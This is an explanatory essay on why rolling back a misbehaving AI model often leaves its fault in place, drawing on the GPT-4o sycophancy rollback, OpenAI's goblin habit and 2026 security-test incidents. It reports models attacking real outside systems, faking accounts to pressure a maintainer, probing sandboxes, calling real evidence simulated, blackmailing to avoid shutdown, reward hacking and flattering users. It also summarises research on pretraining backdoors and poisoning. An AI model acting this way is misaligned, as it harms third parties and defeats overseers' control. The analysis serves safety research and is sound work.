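# Why rolling back a misbehaving AI model often fails to remove the problem

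## What a rollback restores and why people rely on it

A rollback replaces the deployed version of a system with an earlier one. Engineers who run large online services try it first when a release goes wrong, and companies that run AI models have adopted the practice. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, made it flatter users and encourage their impulsive plans. Within days, the company began restoring the previous version. The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), a manual for security teams, recommends returning to the prior model as one way to contain an incident, alongside disabling tools and blocking malicious inputs.

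The step sounds simple. But an AI system has many parts, and a rollback usually puts back only some of them.

### How a chatbot version is made

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, divides the making of a general-purpose AI system into stages: data collection, pretraining, post-training, system integration, deployment, and monitoring and updates after deployment.

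In pretraining, developers run billions or trillions of examples of text, images or audio through a neural network, a web of simple processing units joined by connections of adjustable strength. Those strengths are the model's weights. The training procedure adjusts the weights when the network makes a mistake. Over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, the network learns the patterns in the data. The result is a base model, which has absorbed a great deal of information, but developers have not yet trained it to be an assistant.

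OpenAI shapes ChatGPT's behavior in post-training, which begins with supervised fine-tuning. In this step, the model is trained further on a broad set of ideal responses written by people or by existing models. OpenAI then uses reinforcement learning, in which developers give the model a prompt, score its responses, and adjust the weights so that high-scoring responses become more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The scores combine several reward signals, such as whether the answer is correct, helpful, and safe, and whether users like it. The choice of signals and how much each one counts determine much of the finished model's behavior, and OpenAI says getting them right is difficult.

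A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights at one point in training or release, and every released version of a chatbot is built on at least one. Developers can release a new version without training a new base model. In the year after GPT-4o's launch in May 2024, OpenAI made five major updates to the model in ChatGPT. Each involved new post-training, and many combined several small changes to the training process that staff had first tested individually.

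People use AI models through a system built around the weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of ChatGPT, a system that joins several models, such as GPT-5, to a chat interface, content processing, web access and links to other applications. Developers also write a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives along with the user's text, and add filters that block harmful inputs or outputs. Many systems have a memory that stores facts about a user between conversations, and all of them need serving software to load the weights onto chips and pass text between the user and the model.

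*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) represents an agent (an AI system that takes actions through tools) as six components: the model, the prompts and policies, the memory, the tools, the logic that coordinates them, and the rules that constrain them. Changing any of the last five can alter what the agent does even if the model stays the same.

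An operator who rolls back a model normally restores the previous weights. Whether the rest of the system also reverts depends on how the operator packages its releases.

| Part | What it contributes | Does a return to the previous model replace it? |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | General knowledge and language | Only if the previous version came from a different base model |
| Post-trained weights | Manner, helpfulness, refusals | Yes |
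| Training data and reward signals | The material and scores that shaped the weights | No; they stay in place for the next round of training |
| System prompt | Standing instructions | Only if the operator restores the old prompt too |
| Tools and filters | Actions the system can take, content it blocks | Usually not |
| Memory and user data | What the system has stored about past use | Usually not |
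| Serving software | Running the model and delivering its output | Usually not |

OpenAI handled two of these parts separately in 2025. Its staff edited ChatGPT's system prompt late on a Sunday night to reduce the harm quickly, and on Monday they began restoring the older model, which took about 24 hours. A system also has effects outside itself, and Lonkar points out that restoring a configuration does not reverse irreversible ones, such as an email that an agent has already sent.

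### Fault and failure

Whether a rollback helps depends on where the defect behind the bad behaviour is. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, provides the standard terms for distinguishing the defect from the behaviour. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. A fault is the established or supposed cause of a failure. It is active when it produces an error and dormant otherwise.

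*Reliable releases and rollbacks* (Hilton, 2017), a Google engineer's guide to handling bad releases, mentions a bug that makes a program return errors only for users whose name contains an apostrophe. The defective code is the fault, and it is present from the moment the company releases the program. It has no effect until someone with a name like O'Brien tries to save her settings and gets an error, which is a failure. The company could stop the failures by rejecting every name with an apostrophe, but the fault would still be there.

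In an AI system, the fault may be in the weights, the training data, a reward signal, the system prompt, the configuration or the stored memory. The failure is the wrong or harmful response to a particular input. Users can see and report a failure, but someone has to work out the fault behind it, and operators often decide to roll back before anyone has done so.

### Rollback, fallback, voting and repair

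A fallback is any system that takes over when the main one fails a check or its operator withdraws it. The fallback for an AI model could be an earlier version of the same model, a model from another company, a simple rule-based program or a human operator. Conventional computing has many fallbacks that are not older versions. *Lessons Learned from Twenty Years of Site Reliability Engineering*, by Walcer, Guliani and colleagues, describes one at Google. In March 2020 a change in traffic patterns triggered an undiscovered bug in a type of device used throughout Google's network, causing a substantial regional outage. Google had more than one network backbone, so it could send its high-priority traffic over one that still worked.

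Voting removes the need to switch versions. Several versions process every request and the system returns the answer that most of them give, so the user never sees a mistake made by only one version. In N-version programming, separate teams each write a program from the same specification. *Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) describes the underlying assumption that separate development will minimize coincident failures. Voting can work without anyone having detected a failure, whereas a rollback requires someone or something to decide that the current version is bad.

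Repair removes the fault, which for an AI model may involve cleaning the training data, changing a reward signal and training again. The Coalition for Secure AI separates rollback from repair. It places the return to a prior model under containment, and places finding the root cause, retraining or patching the model, and validating the result under the later steps of eradication and recovery. Avižienis and colleagues describe the same order for software maintenance, where engineers may first isolate a fault with a workaround and remove it afterwards. A rollback takes the faulty version out of use, but until someone repairs the fault, it remains in that version and in whatever process produced it.

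"Rollback" also has an older sense in research on fault tolerance, where it means returning a running program to a saved state and letting the same program try again. The second attempt may well succeed if the error came from what Avižienis and colleagues call an elusive fault, one whose effects engineers cannot reliably reproduce. Retrying does not help with solid faults, which produce the same error whenever the same conditions recur. Avižienis and colleagues write that a system needs separately designed versions to handle those. Rolling back an AI model differs from a retry because it changes the version.

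### Why reverting works for ordinary software

Hilton writes that at Google "rollbacks are normal". A team that finds or reasonably suspects an error in a new release rolls it back before investigating, and nobody treats a request for a rollback as an attack on the people who wrote the code.

The alternative is to roll forward by writing a quick patch and releasing it on top of the faulty version. Hilton argues that mistakes in coding, testing or deployment are almost inevitable when a developer is working with a manager standing at the desk and more users hitting errors every minute. Google has repeatedly seen hurried fixes leave the original problem in place or make matters worse. Even a patch that works takes the service further from its last known-good state, to a release that has not been through the usual testing.

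The old version avoids most of this. It is the same program that ran last week, and it has served real traffic, so the engineers know roughly how often it failed and on what. They can also restore it before they understand what went wrong, so Google's *A Collection of Best Practices for Production Services* puts rollback ahead of diagnosis to shorten recovery time.

Reverting the latest change is also a good first guess when a service fails, because outages tend to start with a change. Google's *Introduction* to its book on site reliability engineering, the discipline of keeping such services running, attributes roughly 70% of outages to changes in a live system. Google's *Results of Postmortem Analysis*, which draws on thousands of internal outage reports from 2010 to 2017, is consistent with that. New program releases triggered 37% of outages, configuration changes 31%, changes in user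 behaviour 9%, and hardware 2%. These figures are for triggers, though, and a new release can trigger an outage by exposing a defect that had long existed elsewhere in the system.

Safe rollbacks require preparation. Hilton recommends that a team that has not rolled back for a few weeks do so while nothing is wrong, to check that it still works. He also describes a case where restoring the old program is unsafe. Suppose a team installs a release that needs an extra database column, changes the database, and then discovers a bug. If it restores the old program, that program will be running with a database layout nobody has tested it with. Hilton's remedy is to split the change into steps. Starting from version *v*, the team first releases version *v*+1, which is identical except that it can also handle the new layout. Then it changes the database, and finally it releases version *v*+2, which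 contains the new features. If either release has a problem, the team can go back one version without changing the database.

### The argument for rollback in four premises

The case for rolling back a misbehaving AI model borrows this reasoning. Written out, it needs four things to be true:

1. The earlier version does not have the fault.
2. The fault lies in what the rollback restores.
3. The system that takes over will not fail on the same inputs.
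4. The operator notices the failure and makes the switch in time.

The apostrophe bug meets all of these conditions. Last week's program did not contain the defective code. The defect is in the program, which the rollback replaces, and not in the database, which it leaves alone. The old program will save O'Brien's settings. The engineers see the errors before many people have run into them. Catching the errors this early takes some work even here, because a bug that affects only a small share of requests may not show up in the overall error rate until most servers are running the new release. Hilton therefore suggests tracking errors separately for each version and trying new releases on a small part of the traffic first, a practice engineers call canarying.

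Premise 3 requires more than premise 1. Suppose last week's program didn't have the new bug but had an older one that cut every name off at the apostrophe. Rolling back would remove the new bug, but O'Brien still couldn't save her settings correctly. Two systems can fail on the same input because they share a fault or because the input triggers a different fault in each, and the result is much the same for the user.

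Premise 3 therefore matters for every kind of fallback, not only an earlier version. An operator that switches to another company's model no longer has to ask what its own model's previous release contained. But it still needs the replacement to handle the requests that the first model got wrong, since those requests were the reason it switched.

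## When the earlier version already has the fault

In the apostrophe example, last week's program was safe to restore because the new release had introduced the defect. Operators of AI models often can't tell as clearly which version introduced a fault. OpenAI restored an earlier version of GPT-4o within days of a bad update in April 2025, and reporters later found that the restored version was sycophantic too.

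### The GPT-4o rollback

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation that draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, describes how OpenAI developed the update it later withdrew. Engineers built many versions of GPT-4o with slightly different training recipes and kept the handful that scored best on tests of intelligence and safety. The company then ran A/B tests, giving different versions to different groups of users. Users preferred the responses of the winning version, which staff called HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

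HH combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. In its early assessment, OpenAI concluded that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them against the facts or their interests. The ratings are useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes favour the more agreeable answer.

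The update generally did well in OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared test questions, and in its A/B tests. But none of the evaluations in the release process measured sycophancy. Experienced staff also talk to each candidate model before launch, which the company calls a "vibe check", and some of them reported that this one felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because the users who had tried it liked it, and later admitted that this was the wrong decision.

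The accounts of that warning conflict. OpenAI wrote that sycophancy had not come up explicitly in its hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about changes in tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate users with over-the-top language. According to three employees, the team created a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

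OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April, and users complained right away. One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. By Sunday the company had decided to act, and it made the prompt edit and day-long rollback described earlier. The rollback was good if judged only by its speed.

Which version the rollback restored is less clear. OpenAI's account refers only to the previous version of GPT-4o, and the company's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, describes an earlier version with "more balanced behavior". Hill and Valentino-DeVries identify it as GG, a version from late March, and report that GG was itself sycophantic. Both descriptions could be true, since GG may have flattered users less than HH did but still too much. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave the reporters' version some support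 when he wrote on X after the episode that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, which must include at least one update before HH.

The problem may also predate GG. In March, Altman and other leaders received a wave of puzzling emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. GG came out late that month, so some of those people may have been using an earlier version. Such emails are weak evidence about any particular version, but they give reason to doubt that rolling back one more version would have fixed the problem.

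OpenAI had a reason not to go back further, since doing so would have lost the March update's improvements in mathematics, science and coding. A developer of ordinary software can often remove one bad change and keep the rest of a release. That is much harder with a model, because the same weights produce both the better code and the flattery. Each further step back therefore loses more improvements, and the operator has to accept that loss before it knows whether the older version behaves any better.

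OpenAI also lacked a good way to check. It had released both GG and HH without a sycophancy evaluation, and began adding one only after the rollback. Its competitor Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022. On 8 May, Steven Adler, who had led OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities, argued in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* (sjadler, 2025) that the company had not run the right tests, and wondered what they would have shown.

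A larger improvement came in August 2025, when OpenAI made a different model, GPT-5, the default in ChatGPT. GPT-5 was less validating than GPT-4o and pushed back against delusional thinking. In October, Common Sense Media, a non-profit that reviews media for families, and a team of Stanford psychiatrists compared the two models. They found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems, although it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. Some users disliked the change and said they felt they had lost a friend.

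More than three months passed between the rollback and GPT-5. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT in 2025. Nine were hospitalized and three died. They do not sort these cases by version, so the count doesn't measure how much harm the restored version did, but it shows that the trouble extended well beyond the four or five days HH was in service.

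### How far back is far enough

Going back one version removes a fault only if the latest update introduced it. That is more likely when people notice faults before the developer releases another update.

Suppose a developer releases an update every 30 days, and one update introduces a fault that every later version keeps. People take 60 days on average to notice the fault, and the chance of someone noticing on a given day is the same however long it has been there (an exponential waiting time). The developer rolls back as soon as someone notices.

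The latest update is the origin of the fault only if someone notices before the next update comes out, which means within 30 days. The probability of that is

1 − e^(−30/60) ≈ 0.39.

In the other 61% of cases, the previous version has the fault too. Across all cases, going back two versions reaches a clean one if someone notices the fault within 60 days, which has probability 1 − e^(−60/60), or about 0.63. In general, if updates come every *d* days and people take *m* days on average to notice, going back *k* versions reaches a clean one with probability 1 − e^(−*kd*/*m*).

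| Average time to notice | One version back is clean | Two versions back is clean | Steps needed for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 1 |
| 10 days | 95% | over 99% | 1 |
| 30 days | 63% | 86% | 3 |
| 60 days | 39% | 63% | 5 |
| 120 days | 22% | 39% | 10 |

With a two-day average, going back one version is almost always enough. The Google engineers in the previous section are roughly in this situation, since they watch error rates and see a bad release soon after it goes out. With a 60-day average, the developer has to go back five versions for a 90% chance of a clean one, to a model that is five or six months old. Few companies would want to put a model that old back into service, because they would lose the improvements made since then, like the March improvements OpenAI wanted to keep.

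GPT-4o seems to have had both a fault that people caught quickly and one that lasted longer. People noticed HH's extreme flattery within two days, and going back one version removed it. By then, GG had been in service and sycophantic for about a month without prompting a rollback. Operators can't infer how long a subtle fault has been present from how quickly they found an obvious one.

The result depends on the assumptions, and the exponential one is fairly favorable to rollback because it implies that people catch many faults early, even when the average delay is long. If every fault took exactly 60 days to surface, going back one version would never work. Rollback works more often when updates are less frequent. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year, or one about every 70 days. At that pace, going back one version would succeed 69% of the time with the same 60-day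 average delay. But updates don't come at regular intervals, and only about four weeks separated GG from HH.

A behaviour such as flattery comes in degrees, and a model may misbehave often in one situation and rarely in another. The assumption most likely to fail is therefore that a version either has the fault or doesn't. Finding out whether an earlier version would have done better requires testing it in the same situation. Researchers did this for many models at once after a series of incidents in 2026.

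### Replaying the 2026 security-test incidents

In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published an assessment of four cases in which its models had got into real outside systems during capture-the-flag exercises. In these exercises, a model has to break into a practice network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The models were told in their prompts that there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left it available. The cases involved Claude Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.7, an early checkpoint of Opus 4.6 and an internal research model.

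The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a separate incident in July. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that it had deliberately given the models internet access. Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions in nine of AISI's 43 runs. AISI (2026) found that no real-world harm resulted. Company and government evaluators switch off some of the safeguards used in released models for tests of this kind, so the incidents show what the models do without those safeguards.

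Other developers had similar trouble. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), AISI's full study of its incident, cites cases involving models from OpenAI, Meta and Google. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that Meta's tests, like Anthropic's, were accidentally connected to the internet.

Anthropic's list of models is already a problem for premise 1. Opus 4.7 is older than Mythos 5, and it had downloaded user data from a real company and deleted a user's account. The early version of Opus 4.6 had broken into a third party's systems in January, but Anthropic didn't find that case until August because its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had missed it. That seven-month delay is much longer than anything in the table above, and by then the company had moved on to Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and then Mythos 5.

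The older model also seems to have had a different fault. Opus 4.7 recognised its target was a real company but assumed the exercise covered it, because the name matched and the site was reachable. When Anthropic replayed the incident with an added notice that access was not permitted, Opus 4.7 acted against the company in 23% of runs, down from about 69%. Adding more evidence that the company was real had almost no effect.

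Mythos 5 kept describing the real internet as a simulation. When Anthropic showed separate copies of the model the same evidence one piece at a time, the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly acknowledged this in its reasoning for about 1% of its actions. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, meaning that the model interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue. An operator who went back from Mythos 5 to Opus 4.7 could have reduced one fault and still seen a similar failure caused by the other.

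Researchers then measured how often different Claude models would do such things. Järviniemi and colleagues put models through 100 simulated security exercises and counted the runs in which a model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. Anthropic built its own simulated exercise and counted severely harmful actions, such as faking an identity or breaking into a third party's system. It also gave models coding tasks that they could not complete without probing or crossing the boundary of their sandbox, the closed environment they are supposed to work in. The models below are listed roughly from oldest to newest.

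| Claude model | Tried to deliver malicious code (AISI) | Severely harmful action (Anthropic) | Tried to leave the sandbox (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | – | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | – | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | – | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 60% | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | – | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 1% | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | 33% | 0% |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | – | – |

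Rolling back from Mythos 5 to Opus 4.8 would have lowered the rate on all three tests, though not to zero on any of them. Rolling back to Sonnet 4.6 would have helped in the security exercise but probably made the sandbox problem worse. Rolling back from Mythos 5.1 to Mythos 5 would have been a serious mistake, because it would have raised the rate of attempted attacks in AISI's exercises from 0.3% to 60%.

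The ranking also changes with the situation. Anthropic took the transcripts of three incidents, stopped each just before a harmful action, and let other models choose the next step. In the Mythos 5 transcript, Opus 5 held back every time and Mythos 5 only about 23% of the time. In the internal research model's transcript, Opus 5 almost never held back, while the much older Opus 4.6 did so about 85% of the time. Anthropic acknowledges that a single step in the middle of another model's work is a poor guide to what a model would do from the start. Still, an operator who had replayed only one of these two incidents could have chosen the wrong version for the other.

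Mythos 5's best-known weakness, biased reasoning, was also present in earlier models. Anthropic scored its models for this in 12 simulated scenarios, on a scale from 1 (best) to 10. Mythos 5 averaged about 4. Most of the older models, back to the Claude 4 series, averaged between 4.5 and 5.9, although Mythos Preview, an earlier model in the Mythos line, averaged about 2.4. Anthropic had not been tracking this behaviour closely before it investigated the incidents. The older models with worse scores still took severely harmful actions less often than Mythos 5 in the security exercise, so a model's score for biased reasoning is not enough to predict how often it will do damage.

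Even an alternative version from the same round of training might not have solved the problem. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of which included some early training tasks meant to teach the model to respect limits. The version without them did slightly worse on the company's alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as intended, but staff found it much more usable. As with GG, usefulness counted against the safer choice, and Anthropic released the more usable version. The company now considers leaving out those tasks a mistake, but it also reports that both versions behaved in similar ways at slightly different rates, so switching versions would have been a modest improvement at best.

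The newer Claude models were more likely to recognise a test, which weakens all these comparisons. In AISI's exercises, Mythos 5's reasoning raised the possibility of an alignment evaluation in only 2% of runs, while the later Claude models' reasoning did so much more often. A model may behave better when it expects its conduct to be checked, so Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot confidently attribute the lower attack rates to better alignment. Rolling back from Mythos 5.1 to Mythos 5 still looks like a bad idea, but the real difference between them may be smaller than the measured one.

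Simulation can also raise the rates. In Anthropic's security exercise, models took severely harmful actions only when their reasoning correctly treated some part of the situation as fake. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend taking misbehaviour in simulations seriously, partly because in July Mythos 5 called real people simulated and attacked them.

Among OpenAI's models, the older versions did better in AISI's exercises. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 7% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32%. Astra's figure is hard to interpret because in 89% of runs its reasoning included the claim that its tool results were fabricated. On these figures alone, though, going back to GPT-5.5 would help.

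GPT-5.5 made no attacks in the 100 exercises, but its reasons make that result less reassuring. Its reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles, while GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra more often wrote that an attack would be harmful or outside the task. In a separate experiment, Järviniemi and colleagues used simulated tools to resume the July incident with other models in place of Mythos 5, starting when it was about to submit its malicious code. GPT-5.5 frequently continued the attack, even in conditions where it answered, when asked directly, that this would harm real people. So did Opus 4.8, Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol; only Opus 5.5 did not. In the terms of Avižienis and colleagues, GPT-5.5's fault was dormant in the 100 exercises and became active once another model had prepared the attack.

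## How training passes a fault from one version to the next

As with the GPT-4o updates, developers usually make a new version from an existing base model and train it with many of the same examples and reward signals as before. They may also add text that an earlier version wrote. A fault can pass to the new version through the base model, the examples, the reward signals, or the added text.

OpenAI traced one fairly harmless fault back to its source, and the account covers every route except the base model.

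### OpenAI's goblins

Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company worked out why. In November 2025, after GPT-5.1 launched, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and staff began checking it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked them to include "goblin" and "gremlin" in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% after the launch and "gremlin" by 52%, which didn't look especially alarming at the time.

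The habit grew with GPT-5.4, and a second investigation found that it was concentrated in Nerdy, one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose. Nerdy's system prompt asked for playful language. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", so the word was about 78 times as common per response under Nerdy as elsewhere.

The prompt accounted for some of this, but not for the rise from one release to the next. OpenAI had also trained its models in the personality, using a separate reward signal for it. Staff used Codex, the company's coding agent, to compare responses to the same task with and without creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets they audited, the Nerdy reward tended to score the responses with creature words higher, which nobody had intended.

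The company applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. Yet as training went on, creature words became more common without the prompt too, and by nearly the same proportion. The same weights produce every personality, so an adjustment made under one prompt can change what the model writes under another. OpenAI describes a feedback loop that can then spread such a habit further:

1. The reward signal favours a playful style.
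2. Some of the high-scoring responses contain a creature word.
3. The model uses creature words more often in the responses it writes during training.
4. Developers reuse some of those responses as examples for supervised fine-tuning.
5. Training on these examples makes the model still more likely to use the words.

Once a habit is in a training dataset as well as in the reward signal, removing the reward no longer removes the habit. In March 2026, OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, removed the reward that had encouraged mentions of creatures, and filtered creature words from its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and its fine-tuning examples contained many goblins and gremlins, as well as raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, but it still mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 had.

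Employees noticed GPT-5.5 mentioning goblins and similar creatures as soon as they tested it in Codex. As a stopgap, OpenAI added an instruction to leave the creatures out unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant", as quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. The instruction suppressed the behavior but left its cause in the model's weights.

OpenAI does not report retraining the same model without the Nerdy reward, which would have been the cleanest test. Its evidence is that mention rates rose together and that it found the creatures in the examples. This is still better evidence than most operators have when they decide on a rollback. Rolling back from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.4 would have reduced mentions of goblins, but a version without the habit would have had to predate GPT-5.1, and OpenAI thinks the habit may have started even earlier.

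### A common base model

Mentions of goblins are easy to count, but a tendency that comes from pretraining is harder to trace because it may depend on text scattered across much of the internet.

In 2025 Anthropic published experiments in which models from several developers faced fictional dilemmas. In one, the model could avoid being shut down by blackmailing an engineer, and Claude Opus 4 did so in up to 96% of runs. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, the company now believes this tendency came largely from the pretrained model and that post-training failed to remove it. Its other main hypothesis was that rewards in post-training had accidentally encouraged the behaviour.

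The longer technical version of *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly all of Claude 4's post-training in harmless behaviour consisted of chats without tools, whereas the model could take actions in the blackmail scenario. Kutasov and colleagues think that when post-training doesn't cover a situation, a model tends to revert to what it learned in pretraining, which included plenty of science fiction about badly behaved AIs.

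Two results support this. When Anthropic ran a scaled-down version of its post-training on a smaller model, the rate of misbehaviour fell slightly, then levelled off early. In a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude, so the safety training seems to have been partly tied to the Claude character. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a risk report on Mythos Preview, identifies pretraining as the root cause of blackmail in Claude models generally. Replacing one version with another built on the same pretrained model would leave that cause in place.

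A developer can't easily pretrain a commercial model twice to check such an explanation. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) instead pretrained smaller models, each with 6.9 billion parameters (adjustable weights), and varied only the text about AI in the pretraining data. They then asked each model to choose between a good and a bad action in thousands of scenarios. The model trained on ordinary web text chose the bad action 45% of the time. Filtering out most discussion of AI lowered that to 31%, and adding synthetic documents about well-behaved AIs lowered it to 9%.

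The four models then went through identical post-training, but a difference from pretraining remained. With a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model pretrained on text about well-behaved AIs chose badly 9% of the time, and the ordinary one 34%.

A worse base model doesn't always become a worse chatbot. Tice and colleagues gave a model extra documents about badly behaved AIs, which raised its rate of bad behaviour to 51% before post-training. After post-training, it did better than the ordinary model. They suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to target. So a developer has to test the finished version to find out whether it is worse.

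### Faults planted in the pretraining data

Much pretraining text comes from the public web, where anyone can publish, so someone could also plant a fault in a base model deliberately. The fault researchers usually study is a backdoor, which leaves the model behaving normally until its input contains a trigger. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) measured how much planted text this takes in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team, which included staff from Anthropic, AISI and the Alan Turing Institute, pretrained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The planted documents taught the models to produce gibberish after the trigger.

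An attacker could compromise models of every size tested by planting 250 documents in the training data, but 100 were too few. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the planted documents made up 0.00016% of their training data. Researchers had generally assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make larger models harder to compromise.

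Souly and colleagues did not establish whether a backdoor from pretraining survives realistic post-training. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They pretrained models on data containing 0.1% planted text, then turned them into agents that run commands on a computer. All the training after pretraining was clean and consisted of supervised fine-tuning, then training on human preferences, then reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

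With the more effective of two kinds of trigger, the largest model, which has 4 billion parameters, ran the planted command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.0% of prompts after the first stage of post-training. The figure was 91.3% after the second stage and 92.7% after the third. With the other kind of trigger, the same model's final figure was 10.5%. Smaller models ran the command on fewer prompts. With the more effective trigger, the final figure was 51.9% for the middle model and 13.1% for the smallest.

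Counting 32 attempts gives higher rates than counting one, although a deployed agent does get many tries. A 0.1% share is also far more planted text than 250 documents, but the largest model still sometimes responded to the trigger when the share was one part in 200,000.

A developer would have had trouble noticing the backdoor. On ordinary capability tests after pretraining, the 4-billion-parameter models with the backdoor averaged 58.5% and the clean one 58.3%. The base models rarely responded to the trigger, and the backdoor became apparent once fine-tuning had taught them the format of a conversation. A developer who tested only the base model could therefore have concluded that it was clean and built several versions on it.

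### Reused examples and rewards

If a developer keeps a fine-tuning dataset for the next version, adding better examples may not dilute the bad ones enough to remove a fault. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an existing chatbot, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on a mixture of clean examples and examples that taught it to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. The effect depended on the number of bad examples, and increasing the clean ones from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. The bad examples were planted and followed a consistent pattern, so accidental faults may be easier to dilute. But the goblins in GPT-5.5's data also formed a small, consistent pattern in a much larger set.

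Gaps in a dataset also carry over. Claude 4's safety examples covered only chat, which had been enough for earlier models that people mostly talked to but was no longer enough when people began giving models tools.

Reusing a reward signal repeats its errors. The signal often comes from a reward model, a second AI model that is trained on human judgments of which answers are better and then scores new answers. This model usually starts out as a language model too. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared ten reward models built on two families of language model, Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama. When scoring one-word answers to the question of what the greatest thing ever was, a Gemma-based reward model gave its highest scores to variations of "Love" and a Llama-based one to variations of "Freedom", though the same developer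 had trained both on the same human judgments. The underlying base models showed the same difference.

One-word answers are very different from misbehaviour, but the result means that a reward model and the model it trains can share a flaw when both come from the same base model. Kutasov and colleagues met a similar problem while trying to repair the blackmail behaviour. They gathered examples of good conduct and used Anthropic's reward model to select the best. This worked worse than having an ordinary language model filter them. They think this was because the reward model, like Claude, was poor at identifying the right behaviour in these situations.

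Software errors also persist from one version to the next. Anthropic does not want its reward signals to depend on a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, because a model penalized for admitting to bad intentions might stop writing them down. The essay *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT* discusses a technical error that exposed this reasoning to the scoring in about 8% of training episodes for Mythos Preview. The error had also gone unnoticed in the training of Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, so rolling back from Mythos Preview to either of them would have restored a model trained with the same error.

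People disagree about whether the error changed any model's behaviour. One commenter on the essay argued that the affected tasks, such as office work, were scored only on the finished result, so the reasoning would not have influenced the score. Another replied that the scoring could well have penalised a stated intention to cheat. One contributor to the essay thinks Claude models do write down less of their reasoning than OpenAI's, but doubts that these accidents are the main cause.

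Before training a model, Anthropic checks the training tasks for ways to earn a high score without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. According to its risk report, Anthropic found and fixed numerous problems this way before training Mythos Preview but missed others, and the model did some reward hacking of a kind that staff had seen in previous training runs.

### What a model's outputs can carry

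OpenAI could search its examples for goblins because the words appeared in the text. But in July 2025, Cloud and colleagues showed that a model can pick up a trait from another model's outputs even when those outputs are unrelated to the trait, which they called subliminal learning.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure in which a researcher tells one copy of a model, the teacher, that it loves cats and asks it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers. The researcher discards any answer that contains anything except numbers and separators. A second copy, the student, trains only on the remaining answers and never receives the instruction about cats. When asked for its favourite animal, the student names cats more often than it did before training.

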